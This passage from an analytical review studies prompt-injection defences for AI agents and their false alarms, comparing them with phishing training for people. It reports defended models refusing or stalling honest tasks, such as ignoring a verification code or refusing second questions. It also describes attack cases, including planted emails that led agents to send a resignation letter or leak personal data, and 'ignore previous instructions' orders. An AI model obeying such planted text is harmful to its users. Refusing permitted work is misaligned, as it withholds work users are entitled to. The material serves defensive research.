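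The completion rates may be too high. Completed tasks and tasks that ran out of steps add up to 100% for every model, which would mean that no agent ever finished with a wrong result. That is hard to believe of such small models, especially since the undefended 70B model in Chen and colleagues' tests completed only 59.8% of AgentDojo tasks. The rates may reflect only how often an agent declared a task finished. Comparing defended and undefended models is still informative, because both were measured the same way.

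Li and Zhao also tested the models on a mix of 289 attacks and 61 honest technical texts that contained words often found in attacks, such as "ignore", "override" and "bypass".

| Model | Defence | Attacks refused | Honest texts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 82.7% | 0% |
| Llama-3-8B | StruQ | 37.4% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | SecAlign | 26.7% | 24.6% |
| Mistral-7B | None | 12.8% | 0% |
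| Mistral-7B | StruQ | 18.0% | 54.5% |
| Mistral-7B | SecAlign | 6.6% | 36.1% |

Three of the four defended models did worse in both directions, and the fourth, Mistral with StruQ, caught slightly more attacks. Llama-3 with StruQ refused honest texts nearly twice as often as attacks. Li and Zhao report a milder pattern for Meta-SecAlign, which refused 68.0% of attacks, down from 79.6%, and 0.2% of honest texts, down from 0.6%. (Those last percentages are too small to be shares of 61 texts, and seem to come from a larger set of 500 attacks and 500 honest texts.)

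But Li and Zhao selected the items in the mixed test for showing these failures. They chose 160 of the attacks because an undefended model had refused them and a defended one had not, and the other 129 because they got past several defences. They defined the honest items as texts that an undefended model answers and a defended one refuses. Defended models were therefore bound to do badly. Li and Zhao acknowledge that the test shows what kinds of failure occur but doesn't measure how common they are.

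Llama-3 with SecAlign refused 14 of the 31 honest texts about security but only one of the 30 on other subjects. It would explain how to override a timeout setting, but it refused to explain how to bypass certificate checks during software development. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, found a possible reason in models trained to refuse harmful requests. When they trained a classifier on a model's internal activity to separate harmful from harmless requests, it tended to classify harmless requests that resembled harmful ones as harmful.

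### Model size, training and test format

These losses seem to depend more on how developers build the training examples than on the size of the model. The original SecAlign also badly impaired a model with 70 billion parameters, while Meta-SecAlign caused almost no loss in an 8-billion-parameter model in Li and Zhao's own test.

A difference between Li and Zhao's version of SecAlign and Chen and colleagues' could explain many of the refusals. In one of Li and Zhao's training examples, a user asks for the contents of a file that includes a planted instruction to delete everything. The preferred reply states that the model cannot execute instructions from files, and it doesn't list the contents. In Chen and colleagues' method, the preferred reply does what the user asked. A model trained to refuse when a file contains a planted instruction may well also refuse when the file has none.

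The mixed test's format also puts the defended models at a disadvantage, because many of its attacks are requests for harmful help disguised as fiction or written in code rather than instructions planted in a tool output. Chen and colleagues state that their defence does not cover malicious users. In another of Li and Zhao's examples, the user asks the agent to delete an account "as part of QA testing", a pretext an impostor might use on an employee. Undefended Llama-3 responded with a request for proof of authorisation, while the StruQ version deleted the account. StruQ trains a model to follow the user's instructions and ignore those from any other source, so it offers no protection when the user is lying.

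### Practice on honest guidance

*RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) found a subtler problem. Models with defensive training would start an honest task but stop at a step that a tool output called for. In one example, a user asks an agent to change an account password without further help from the user. The service sends a verification code. The undefended model reads the code and changes the password, but a defended one stops and asks the user for the code, although its tools could retrieve it.

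Dhouib and colleagues blame training that constantly pushes a model away from following planted directions in tool outputs but does little to encourage it to follow honest ones. A model can easily satisfy such training by treating tool outputs as information and never as guidance.

Dhouib and colleagues give eleven examples of honest tasks that two undefended models completed. Models trained with SecAlign++, their name for the Meta-SecAlign recipe, left six unfinished. Models trained to imitate fixed replies left all eleven unfinished. They chose or wrote these tasks to illustrate the problem, so the examples do not show how often it occurs.

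Their own method, RAISED, changes both the examples and the target of training. The undefended model first invents small tasks with working tools, solves them, and writes attacks to plant in the tool outputs. The researchers steer it towards tasks that an agent can finish only by acting on honest guidance, such as an error message that names the correct record. Some of this guidance is written to resemble a planted instruction, so a model trained on these tasks cannot succeed by distrusting anything that sounds like an order.

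The new target is the undefended model's own behaviour. A frozen copy of the model, the teacher, reads the clean version of a task. At each point in its response, the researchers record the probability q(v) that it gives to each possible next token v. The student, a copy in training, reads either the clean or the contaminated version and gives its own probabilities p(v). Training reduces the difference between the two:

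KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(v) × log[q(v)/p(v)]

This sum over all tokens is zero only when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. Contaminated examples therefore train the student to respond as if the attack were absent, and clean ones preserve its ordinary behaviour. DPO doesn't guarantee this, because its loss can fall even when a good reply becomes less likely. For example, the loss would fall if the probability of a good reply dropped from 10% to 5% while that of a bad one dropped from 10% to 0.1%.

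Irpan and colleagues used a similar training target to reduce sycophancy, which risked teaching a model to ignore users who were right. RAISED reduces that risk because both versions contain the honest guidance and differ only in the attack.

The table shows results for Google's open model Gemma-4-12B. AgentDyn is a newer test whose tool outputs can include legitimate third-party instructions that the agent needs to follow.

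| Defence | AgentDojo tasks completed, no attack | AgentDojo attacks that succeeded | AgentDyn tasks completed, no attack | AgentDyn attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 39.5% | 61.7% | 53.4% |
| Reminder of the user's task | 83.5% | 34.1% | 60.0% | 56.1% |
| Markers around tool outputs | 80.4% | 43.9% | 61.7% | 54.6% |
| Filter (PromptGuard 2) | 84.5% | 16.1% | 60.0% | 37.9% |
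| SecAlign++ | 77.3% | 1.1% | 45.6% | 1.0% |
| RAISED | 83.5% | 1.0% | 60.0% | 1.6% |

SecAlign++ and RAISED stopped nearly all the attacks, but SecAlign++ reduced task completion by 7 percentage points on AgentDojo and 16 on AgentDyn. If the researchers' diagnosis is right, the loss should be larger on AgentDyn because it contains more honest guidance. The filter reduces task completion little when there is no attack, but it deletes any tool output it flags as suspicious, including the honest content. Under attack, the share of AgentDojo tasks completed fell from 64.0% to 42.9% with the filter and rose to 80.5% with RAISED.

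The better training tasks helped about as much as the new target. Trained with DPO on tasks from an existing dataset, Gemma completed 48.6% of AgentDyn tasks. Changing only the target raised this to 55.5%, changing only the training tasks raised it to 55.6%, and changing both raised it to 60.0%. The figure fell to 56.7% when the researchers stopped steering the model towards tasks with honest guidance. Attacks succeeded at most 2.3% of the time in every version.

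The older method, SecAlign++, may do little harm to a stronger model's performance. Qwen3.8-27B completed 88.7% of AgentDojo tasks both before and after SecAlign++ training, and slightly more AgentDyn tasks afterwards. It had already resisted most attacks before the training. But on another model, Nemotron, doubling the length of SecAlign++ training cut the success rate of AgentDojo attacks from 4.0% to 0.7% and also lowered the score on a programming test from 64.6% to 13.4%.

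All of these attacks were fixed in advance. Dhouib and colleagues also tried software that rewrites its attacks in response to a particular model, but in most cases no attack succeeded, so the software had no success to learn from. They do not count this as evidence that RAISED would withstand a persistent attacker.

### Warnings in the prompt

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and alter only what it reads. Pai (2026), in *Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks*, tested two defences that only add words to the prompt. One puts markers around a document to show that it is untrusted, and the other repeats the user's task after the document. A third defence has another model rewrite the document in neutral language first.

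Half the attacks were blunt orders to ignore all previous instructions. The others were camouflaged as ordinary content. For example, a paragraph planted in a financial report read like an analyst's commentary and recommended selling. Pai also sorted the failures on the user's real task into refusals, very short replies and wrong answers, which the table gives as counts out of 180 trials.

| Model | Defence | Camouflaged attacks that succeeded | Refusals | Very short replies | Wrong answers |
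|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | None | 14.4% | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Markers | 6.7% | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Reminder | 8.9% | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Rewriting | 4.4% | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 22.2% | 39 | 0 | 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Markers | 23.3% | 43 | 0 | 14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Reminder | 22.2% | 33 | 1 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Rewriting | 10.0% | 0 | 1 | 22 |
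| Gemini 2.0 Flash | None | 21.1% | 2 | 29 | 19 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Markers | 20.0% | 4 | 25 | 19 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Reminder | 20.0% | 0 | 31 | 17 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Rewriting | 3.3% | 0 | 11 | 28 |

The added words helped Haiku but did almost nothing for the other two models against camouflaged attacks. They caused few extra refusals. Llama refused 39 times with no defence and 43 times with the added words. Rewriting the documents ended Llama's refusals, probably because the text no longer sounded like an attack, but some of the answers it then gave were wrong.

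Pai also tested a filter, Llama Guard 4, and reports over-refusal of 90% or more for two of the three models. That figure is the share of failed tasks that ended in a refusal. Refusals made up between 20% and 32% of all trials. Every document in the experiment contained an attack, so these figures don't measure how often a defence would reject a clean one.

Dhouib and colleagues tested such defences on tasks that contained no attack. Repeating the user's request after every tool output cut Gemma's score on a test of multi-step tool use from 57.0% to 33.0%. So a defence can make a model less helpful even without changing the model itself.

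### Robustness and false alarms at Google and OpenAI

Google reports that it made Gemini more resistant to planted instructions without an unacceptable loss of ability. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how researchers used automated attackers to find instructions that made the model leak private information. They then added a warning to the prompt to get better responses, and kept only those that ignored the attack and did what the user had asked. Training on these responses teaches a model to complete the user's task despite an attack, rather than refuse it.

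Across six comparisons, the average success rate of attacks fell from 89% against Gemini 2.0 to 42% against Gemini 2.5, which had the new training. Gemini 2.5 was also a more capable model, so the training may not explain the whole change. Testing only with attacks written for the older model would have overstated the improvement, because their success rate fell from 92% to 18%. One method that adapted its attacks to Gemini 2.5 still succeeded 94.6% of the time when it hid them in calendar events. Adding a warning to the prompt reduced this to 6.2%.

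The evidence that Gemini lost little is its high score on a public leaderboard where people compare chatbots' answers. The leaderboard is a reasonable check on general quality, but it does not measure false alarms, so an agent could score well and still wrongly refuse to use a verification code.

OpenAI measured false alarms, in which a model refuses honest requests that resemble attacks. Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on simple tasks in which a lower-ranking message is meant to make the model break a higher-ranking rule, such as keeping a password secret. An attacker model revised each message in response to the model's answers, and a short program checked whether the model had kept the rule. The researchers also included honest requests that look forbidden, such as asking for a password that the instructions describe as not confidential, and counted a refusal as a failure.

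They then repeated the training without the look-alikes. In the table, keeping the rule counts as a hit and failing an honest look-alike counts as a false alarm. Discrimination (d′) and the criterion (c) are calculated from these two rates.

| Version of GPT-5-Mini | Kept the rule under attack | Failed honest look-alikes | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.1% | 15.0% | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Trained without look-alikes | 95.7% | 16.9% | 2.7 | −0.4 |
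| Trained with look-alikes | 94.1% | 5.0% | 3.2 | 0.0 |

When trained without look-alikes, the model became better at telling attacks from honest requests but also more cautious. Adding look-alikes removed the extra caution and made the model better still at telling the two apart, though it let through slightly more attacks. Adding them also raised its helpfulness score in sensitive conversations from 61.3% to 77.3%.

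Half of the false alarm score comes from requests much like those in training, which makes the result look better than it should. The other half comes from Tensor Trust, a separate set of tasks built around an online game. On those tasks, the model correctly handled 90% of honest requests that resemble attacks, down from 91% before training, while its resistance to attacks by users rose from 86% to 94%. This is good evidence that a model can learn to resist attacks with little increase in false alarms.

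After the training, evaluators also preferred the model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model less often (66% of the time, down from 71%). But people whom OpenAI paid to break the rules succeeded on 11.7% of tasks, down from 36.2%, and the model resisted 100% of attacks in a fixed internal test of prompt injection, up from 44%.

The look-alikes in these tests mostly involve passwords and forbidden words in conversation. An agent that gives out a harmless password when asked might still ignore an honest instruction in an email, so AgentDyn comes closer to measuring the false alarms that matter most for agents. Even in AgentDyn, an agent may fail to finish a task because of an ordinary mistake rather than a false alarm. A more direct test would give an agent pairs of nearly identical tool outputs, one with an honest instruction that the task requires and one with a planted instruction,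 and count how often it followed each.

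## Which findings carry over from people to language models

People and language models can both miss attacks and reject honest requests, but they learn in very different ways. A finding about people should carry over only if its cause also exists in models. The argument that defensive training will give models the same false alarms as people has four steps:

1. Training that stresses attacks and gives no practice on honest cases tends to make people more cautious.
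2. It does so because of which mistakes the training shows and penalises.
3. A model's training can be one-sided in the same way.
4. One-sided training should therefore cause the same false alarms in a model.

### How well the argument holds up

In several experiments, people were more inclined to reject honest material after reading about phishing, studying the Reid technique's signs of lying or receiving tips about phone scams. But the effect is inconsistent. A laboratory test of PhishGuru found no rise in false alarms, even though its comic strips showed only attacks. In one experiment in *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation*, players of *Bad News* trusted real news slightly less. In another, they trusted one set of real news items less and another set more. Most of this evidence comes from quizzes, and none of it concerns how people treat honest visitors.

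The evidence for why people become more cautious is weaker. Singh and colleagues showed that the share of phishing among people's practice emails matters, but they did not test the effect of penalizing one kind of mistake more than the other.

This explanation has better support in models than in people, because developers can train the same model twice and change only one thing. When OpenAI left honest look-alikes out of GPT-5-Mini's training, the model raised more false alarms. The examples are only part of the cause. Dhouib and colleagues recovered about as much lost helpfulness by changing the training target as by changing the tasks.

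The claim that a model's training can be one-sided is the safest, because researchers can read the training data. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that blatant attacks, such as commands to ignore earlier messages, dominate the data behind defences like StruQ and SecAlign. Developers can avoid this, as OpenAI did with its look-alikes.

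One-sided training causes false alarms in models too, but some of them are unlike any that a person would raise. Li and colleagues put two harmless general-knowledge questions in one prompt and counted how often each model refused to answer them.

| Model | Defence | Refused the first question | Refused the second question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | None | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3 | StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% |
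| Llama-3 | SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% |
| Mistral | None | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Mistral | StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% |
| Mistral | SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% |

The defended models seem to have learned to treat whatever comes later as untrusted, much as Chen and colleagues found with SecAlign. A phishing course seems unlikely to make employees answer a customer's first question and refuse the second.

Other false alarms look more like the ones people make. Li and colleagues also tested 113 harmless prompts containing words that are common in attacks. StruQ raised Llama-3's refusals from 7% to 12%, and SecAlign raised them to 16%. Mistral's refusals rose from 3% to 15% with StruQ but fell to zero with SecAlign. Filters that screen text before a model reads it did far worse, with four of the five rejecting more than half of these prompts. Removing the suspicious words cut one filter's rejections from 54% to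 24%. Another filter still rejected 87%, so the words did not cause most of its rejections.

A developer can't find all of a model's false alarms by imagining what would worry a careful employee. Tests for false alarms also need to include harmless variations in order, format and position that no person would find suspicious.

### Findings that should carry over

The need to count both kinds of mistake applies equally to language models, because it follows from arithmetic, not psychology. As Dhouib and colleagues point out, an agent that stops using its tools gives attackers few opportunities, so it can score well on security while failing at its work.

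Practice on honest messages that look like attacks should also carry over. The evidence for it is stronger in models than in people because OpenAI's comparison isolated the effect of these messages, while the human studies that included them differed from the others in many ways. But the honest messages that look like attacks may not be the same for models as for people. Both might mistake an honest email with an urgent tone for an attack, while only a model might make that mistake with an honest instruction at the end of a long document.

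Warnings also seem to affect people and models in similar ways. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) gave 13 models standing instructions with different priorities, such as answering directly, refusing harmful requests or asking for clarification, and measured how often they refused harmful and harmless requests. All 13 models were more inclined to refuse when instructed to refuse than when instructed to answer, with an average criterion (c) of 0.30 and 0.55 respectively. The instructions had smaller effects on how well the models distinguished harmful from harmless requests (d′), and these effects varied between models. More detailed instructions also made the models more cautious, but d′ stayed at about 2.4.

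At that level of discrimination, moving the criterion from 0.55 to 0.30 raises refusals of harmful requests from about 74% to 82%, and refusals of harmless ones from 4% to 7%. General warnings about misleading posts similarly made people believe both true and false headlines less. The comparison is rough, because another model classified the responses, and a human checker agreed with its labels on only 72 of 105. The study also tested instructions rather than training.

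### A million tool outputs

Any detector, human or not, should be as cautious as the frequency of attacks and the harm from each kind of mistake warrant. This matters a great deal for AI agents, which can read large amounts of text containing very few attacks. Suppose a company's agents read 1,000,000 tool outputs, of which 100 are hostile. New training raises the share of attacks they stop from 90% to 98%, but also raises the false alarm rate from 1% to 2%.

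| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks stopped, out of 100 | 90 | 98 |
| Honest outputs wrongly stopped, out of 999,900 | 9,999 | 19,998 |
| Discrimination (d′) | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.5 | 0.0 |

The training stops 8 more attacks and adds 9,999 wrongful stops, or about 1,250 for each extra attack stopped. If each wrongful stop takes one minute of a user's time, the training is worthwhile only when a successful attack does more harm than losing about 21 hours of work. Emptying a bank account easily does that much harm, unlike slipping an advertisement into a summary.

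In this example the agents also became better at telling attacks from honest outputs. If the developer had held false alarms at 1%, the agents would still have stopped about 96 attacks. The added caution therefore stopped only about two more attacks and caused nearly 10,000 wrongful stops.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports error rates for a similar choice. Claude Code is a programming agent, and in auto mode a separate model decides whether to allow actions that could do damage. That model's fast first check wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions and missed 6.6% of 52 real actions that went dangerously beyond what the user wanted. Adding a slower second check of flagged actions reduced wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%.

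If 100 of a million actions were dangerous, the second check would let through about ten more dangerous actions and prevent about 81,000 wrongful blocks. Anthropic decided to use it. The miss rates are imprecise because they come from only 52 actions. Those actions were an overeager agent's own mistakes, not responses to planted instructions.

Developers can also make each false alarm less disruptive, which justifies more caution. When auto mode's classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually finds another way to do the task. Auto mode prompts the user to take over only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

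### Findings that carry over in a different form

People lose much of the benefit of training within weeks or months. A model's parameters stay the same between sessions, so its resistance to a particular attack doesn't fade. But attackers change their methods. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes early attacks that could be as simple as adding orders for AI agents to a Wikipedia page. A later attack looked like a routine email about a company restructuring. The email told the recipient's assistant that the assistant was fully authorised to submit an employee's name and address to a "compliance validation system", and the attack worked half the time in testing.

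Both people and models need repeated training, people to be reminded of old lessons and models to learn from new attacks. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company finds new attacks to train its browser agent on. OpenAI trained another model to write attacks, try them on a simulated agent and revise them. One attack, an email, made the agent send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply.

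Employees who become too suspicious after a briefing may relax as they forget it, but a model that becomes too suspicious in training will keep raising false alarms, such as wrongly ignoring verification codes, until its developer notices and retrains it.

One-sided feedback also works differently for models. An employee who turns away an honest visitor seldom finds out, and may become more distrustful as a result. A model with fixed parameters doesn't learn from its refusals this way, but its developer might draw one-sided lessons from them, because successful attacks are easy to notice, while users who get an incomplete answer may just give up. OpenAI's retraining cycle for Atlas prioritizes attacks that currently succeed, and the post describes no similar search for honest instructions that the agent wrongly ignored. If a developer repeatedly retrained a model only on the attacks it missed,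 each round could make it more cautious.

### Findings that do not carry over

A model can't skip lessons the way people can, because a developer decides which examples it trains on. Employees at UC San Diego Health closed most lesson pages within ten seconds. This difference may help explain why training barely lowered click rates there, while RAISED stopped nearly all the attacks on Gemma. The small effects in the phishing trials are therefore a poor guide to how much training can change a model, for better or worse.

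Resentment of the employer doesn't carry over either, because it depends on a working relationship that a model in training doesn't have. But people who use a protected agent may resent the protection. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 25% of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission requests.

### Scale, repetition and side effects

A company's employees differ, so an email that fools one may not fool another, and the one who notices can warn the rest. Millions of conversations may run on the same model, so a single weakness, or a tendency to mistake legitimate requests for attacks, can affect all of them. But a developer can correct every copy at once, which no employer can do with its staff.

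Attackers can also retry more easily against an AI agent than against a person. A receptionist who gets three strange calls in a morning will probably become suspicious, but an agent may have no memory of earlier attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, independently of the others, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success. An attacker with access to the same model can test messages in private and send only the one that works.

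Developers can train a model on far more examples than employees can be given. Li and Zhao report that StruQ's training used 50,000 pairs, while employees in the UC San Diego Health trial received eight simulated attacks. Developers can therefore include thousands of honest messages that resemble attacks, including kinds that there would be no time to cover in a course for employees.

Defensive training can also change a model's behaviour on tasks unrelated to security, which a phishing course is unlikely to do to people. Dhouib and colleagues put 500 ordinary questions to defended versions of Gemma and measured how far their word choices had moved from the original model's. Training with DPO, the method behind SecAlign, moved them about 29 times as far as RAISED's training target did on the same data. This is a reason to test the models on tasks unrelated to attacks, though it does not prove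 that they became less useful.

### OpenAI's comparison with customer service

In its March 2026 post, OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to get money by lying about a missing refund or making threats, so it gives the worker rules and also limits how much the worker can pay out. OpenAI argues that developers should protect agents in the same way, so that an attack does little damage even when it fools the agent. It recommends asking what controls a human worker would need in the same job.

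OpenAI protects ChatGPT by watching for outside text combined with an action that could do harm, such as sending information to a stranger. It reports that most attacks it knows of fail because the model refuses. If the model complies instead, a separate check called Safe Url looks for information from the conversation that is about to be sent elsewhere. The system then either shows the user the information and asks for permission to send it, or blocks the transfer and tells the agent to find another way.

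The news site The Decoder had already objected to such comparisons when OpenAI likened prompt injection to online scams in December 2025. Its article *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* calls the comparison misleading because social engineering exploits human weaknesses such as inattention and trust, while prompt injection exploits models' inability to reliably tell a user's instructions from an attacker's, which is a technical flaw. Users can learn to avoid scams, but only OpenAI can fix its models, so the comparison risks shifting responsibility to users or making it seem acceptable for agents to fall for scams because people do.

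The Decoder is right that the mechanisms differ. An official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted in ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*, explains that a language model has no built-in distinction between data and instructions and only predicts the next token. Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan add, in Schneier on Security's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, that people have defences that models lack. A fast-food worker, for example, knows what is normal in the job, remembers who has cheated before, and can stop and ask a manager when something feels wrong.

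Separating instructions from data would solve only part of the problem. A forged notice with a landlord's new account number could still fool an agent because it contains false information about something the agent needs to know, not an order to disobey the user. It might fool a human assistant for the same reason. The Decoder also overstates the value of training users, given how little such training achieved in the larger phishing trials.

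Models can still improve despite a technical flaw. The Decoder cited a test in which targeted attacks fooled Claude Opus 4.5 more than 30% of the time. In a July 2026 evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, while 5.8% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with its own automatic reviewer. The attacks were designed for an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so attackers who adapted to the newer models might do better.

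OpenAI's practical advice still applies despite the objection, because limiting damage is useful whether an agent fails for human or technical reasons. The NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* rejects a different comparison, with an older kind of software attack, but reaches much the same conclusion. It describes models as "inherently confusable" and advises developers to manage the remaining risk through design. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, the agency adds that a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that can't tolerate that risk.

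Limits reduce helpfulness in a different way from suspicion. A cap on refunds blocks an honest customer's large claim as well as a liar's, however convincing the evidence. But the company can predict which claims the cap will block and send them to a person with more authority.

### Asking for confirmation

An agent that is unsure can also ask the user before it acts, as an employee might phone a colleague to check a request. This lets a legitimate task continue after a short delay. Developers can encourage agents to ask by instructing them to. In Gupta and Tanwisuth's study, models asked for clarification in 47% of responses when their instructions stressed doing so, compared with 32% under the other instructions.

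Permission requests take up the user's attention, which runs out quickly. Claude Code users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic. Most of those actions are probably harmless, so the company also tested whether people notice a dangerous one. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The auto mode classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and its performance did not decline during a session.

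The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful, and Anthropic was testing a feature it wanted to promote. But the decline is consistent with findings on baggage screeners, who miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

Asking users to confirm could therefore undo much of the benefit of better detection. Suppose the agents in the invented example asked users about each of the 20,096 outputs they flagged after training. At ten seconds each, users would spend about 56 hours answering. If they rejected only 13.6% of the attacks, they would stop about 13 of the 98 that the agents had correctly flagged. A warning that explained the suspicion might work better than a routine request, but users would still see about 200 false alarms for every real attack.

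People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its permission requests, although the plans may also be wrong more often. This is a reason for AI agents to ask for approval only before a few consequential actions, such as a payment, and to leave routine decisions to automatic checks.

Some actions may be too dangerous to handle with a confirmation request. Anthropic designed auto mode never to approve sending code or passwords to an outside destination. A user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand.
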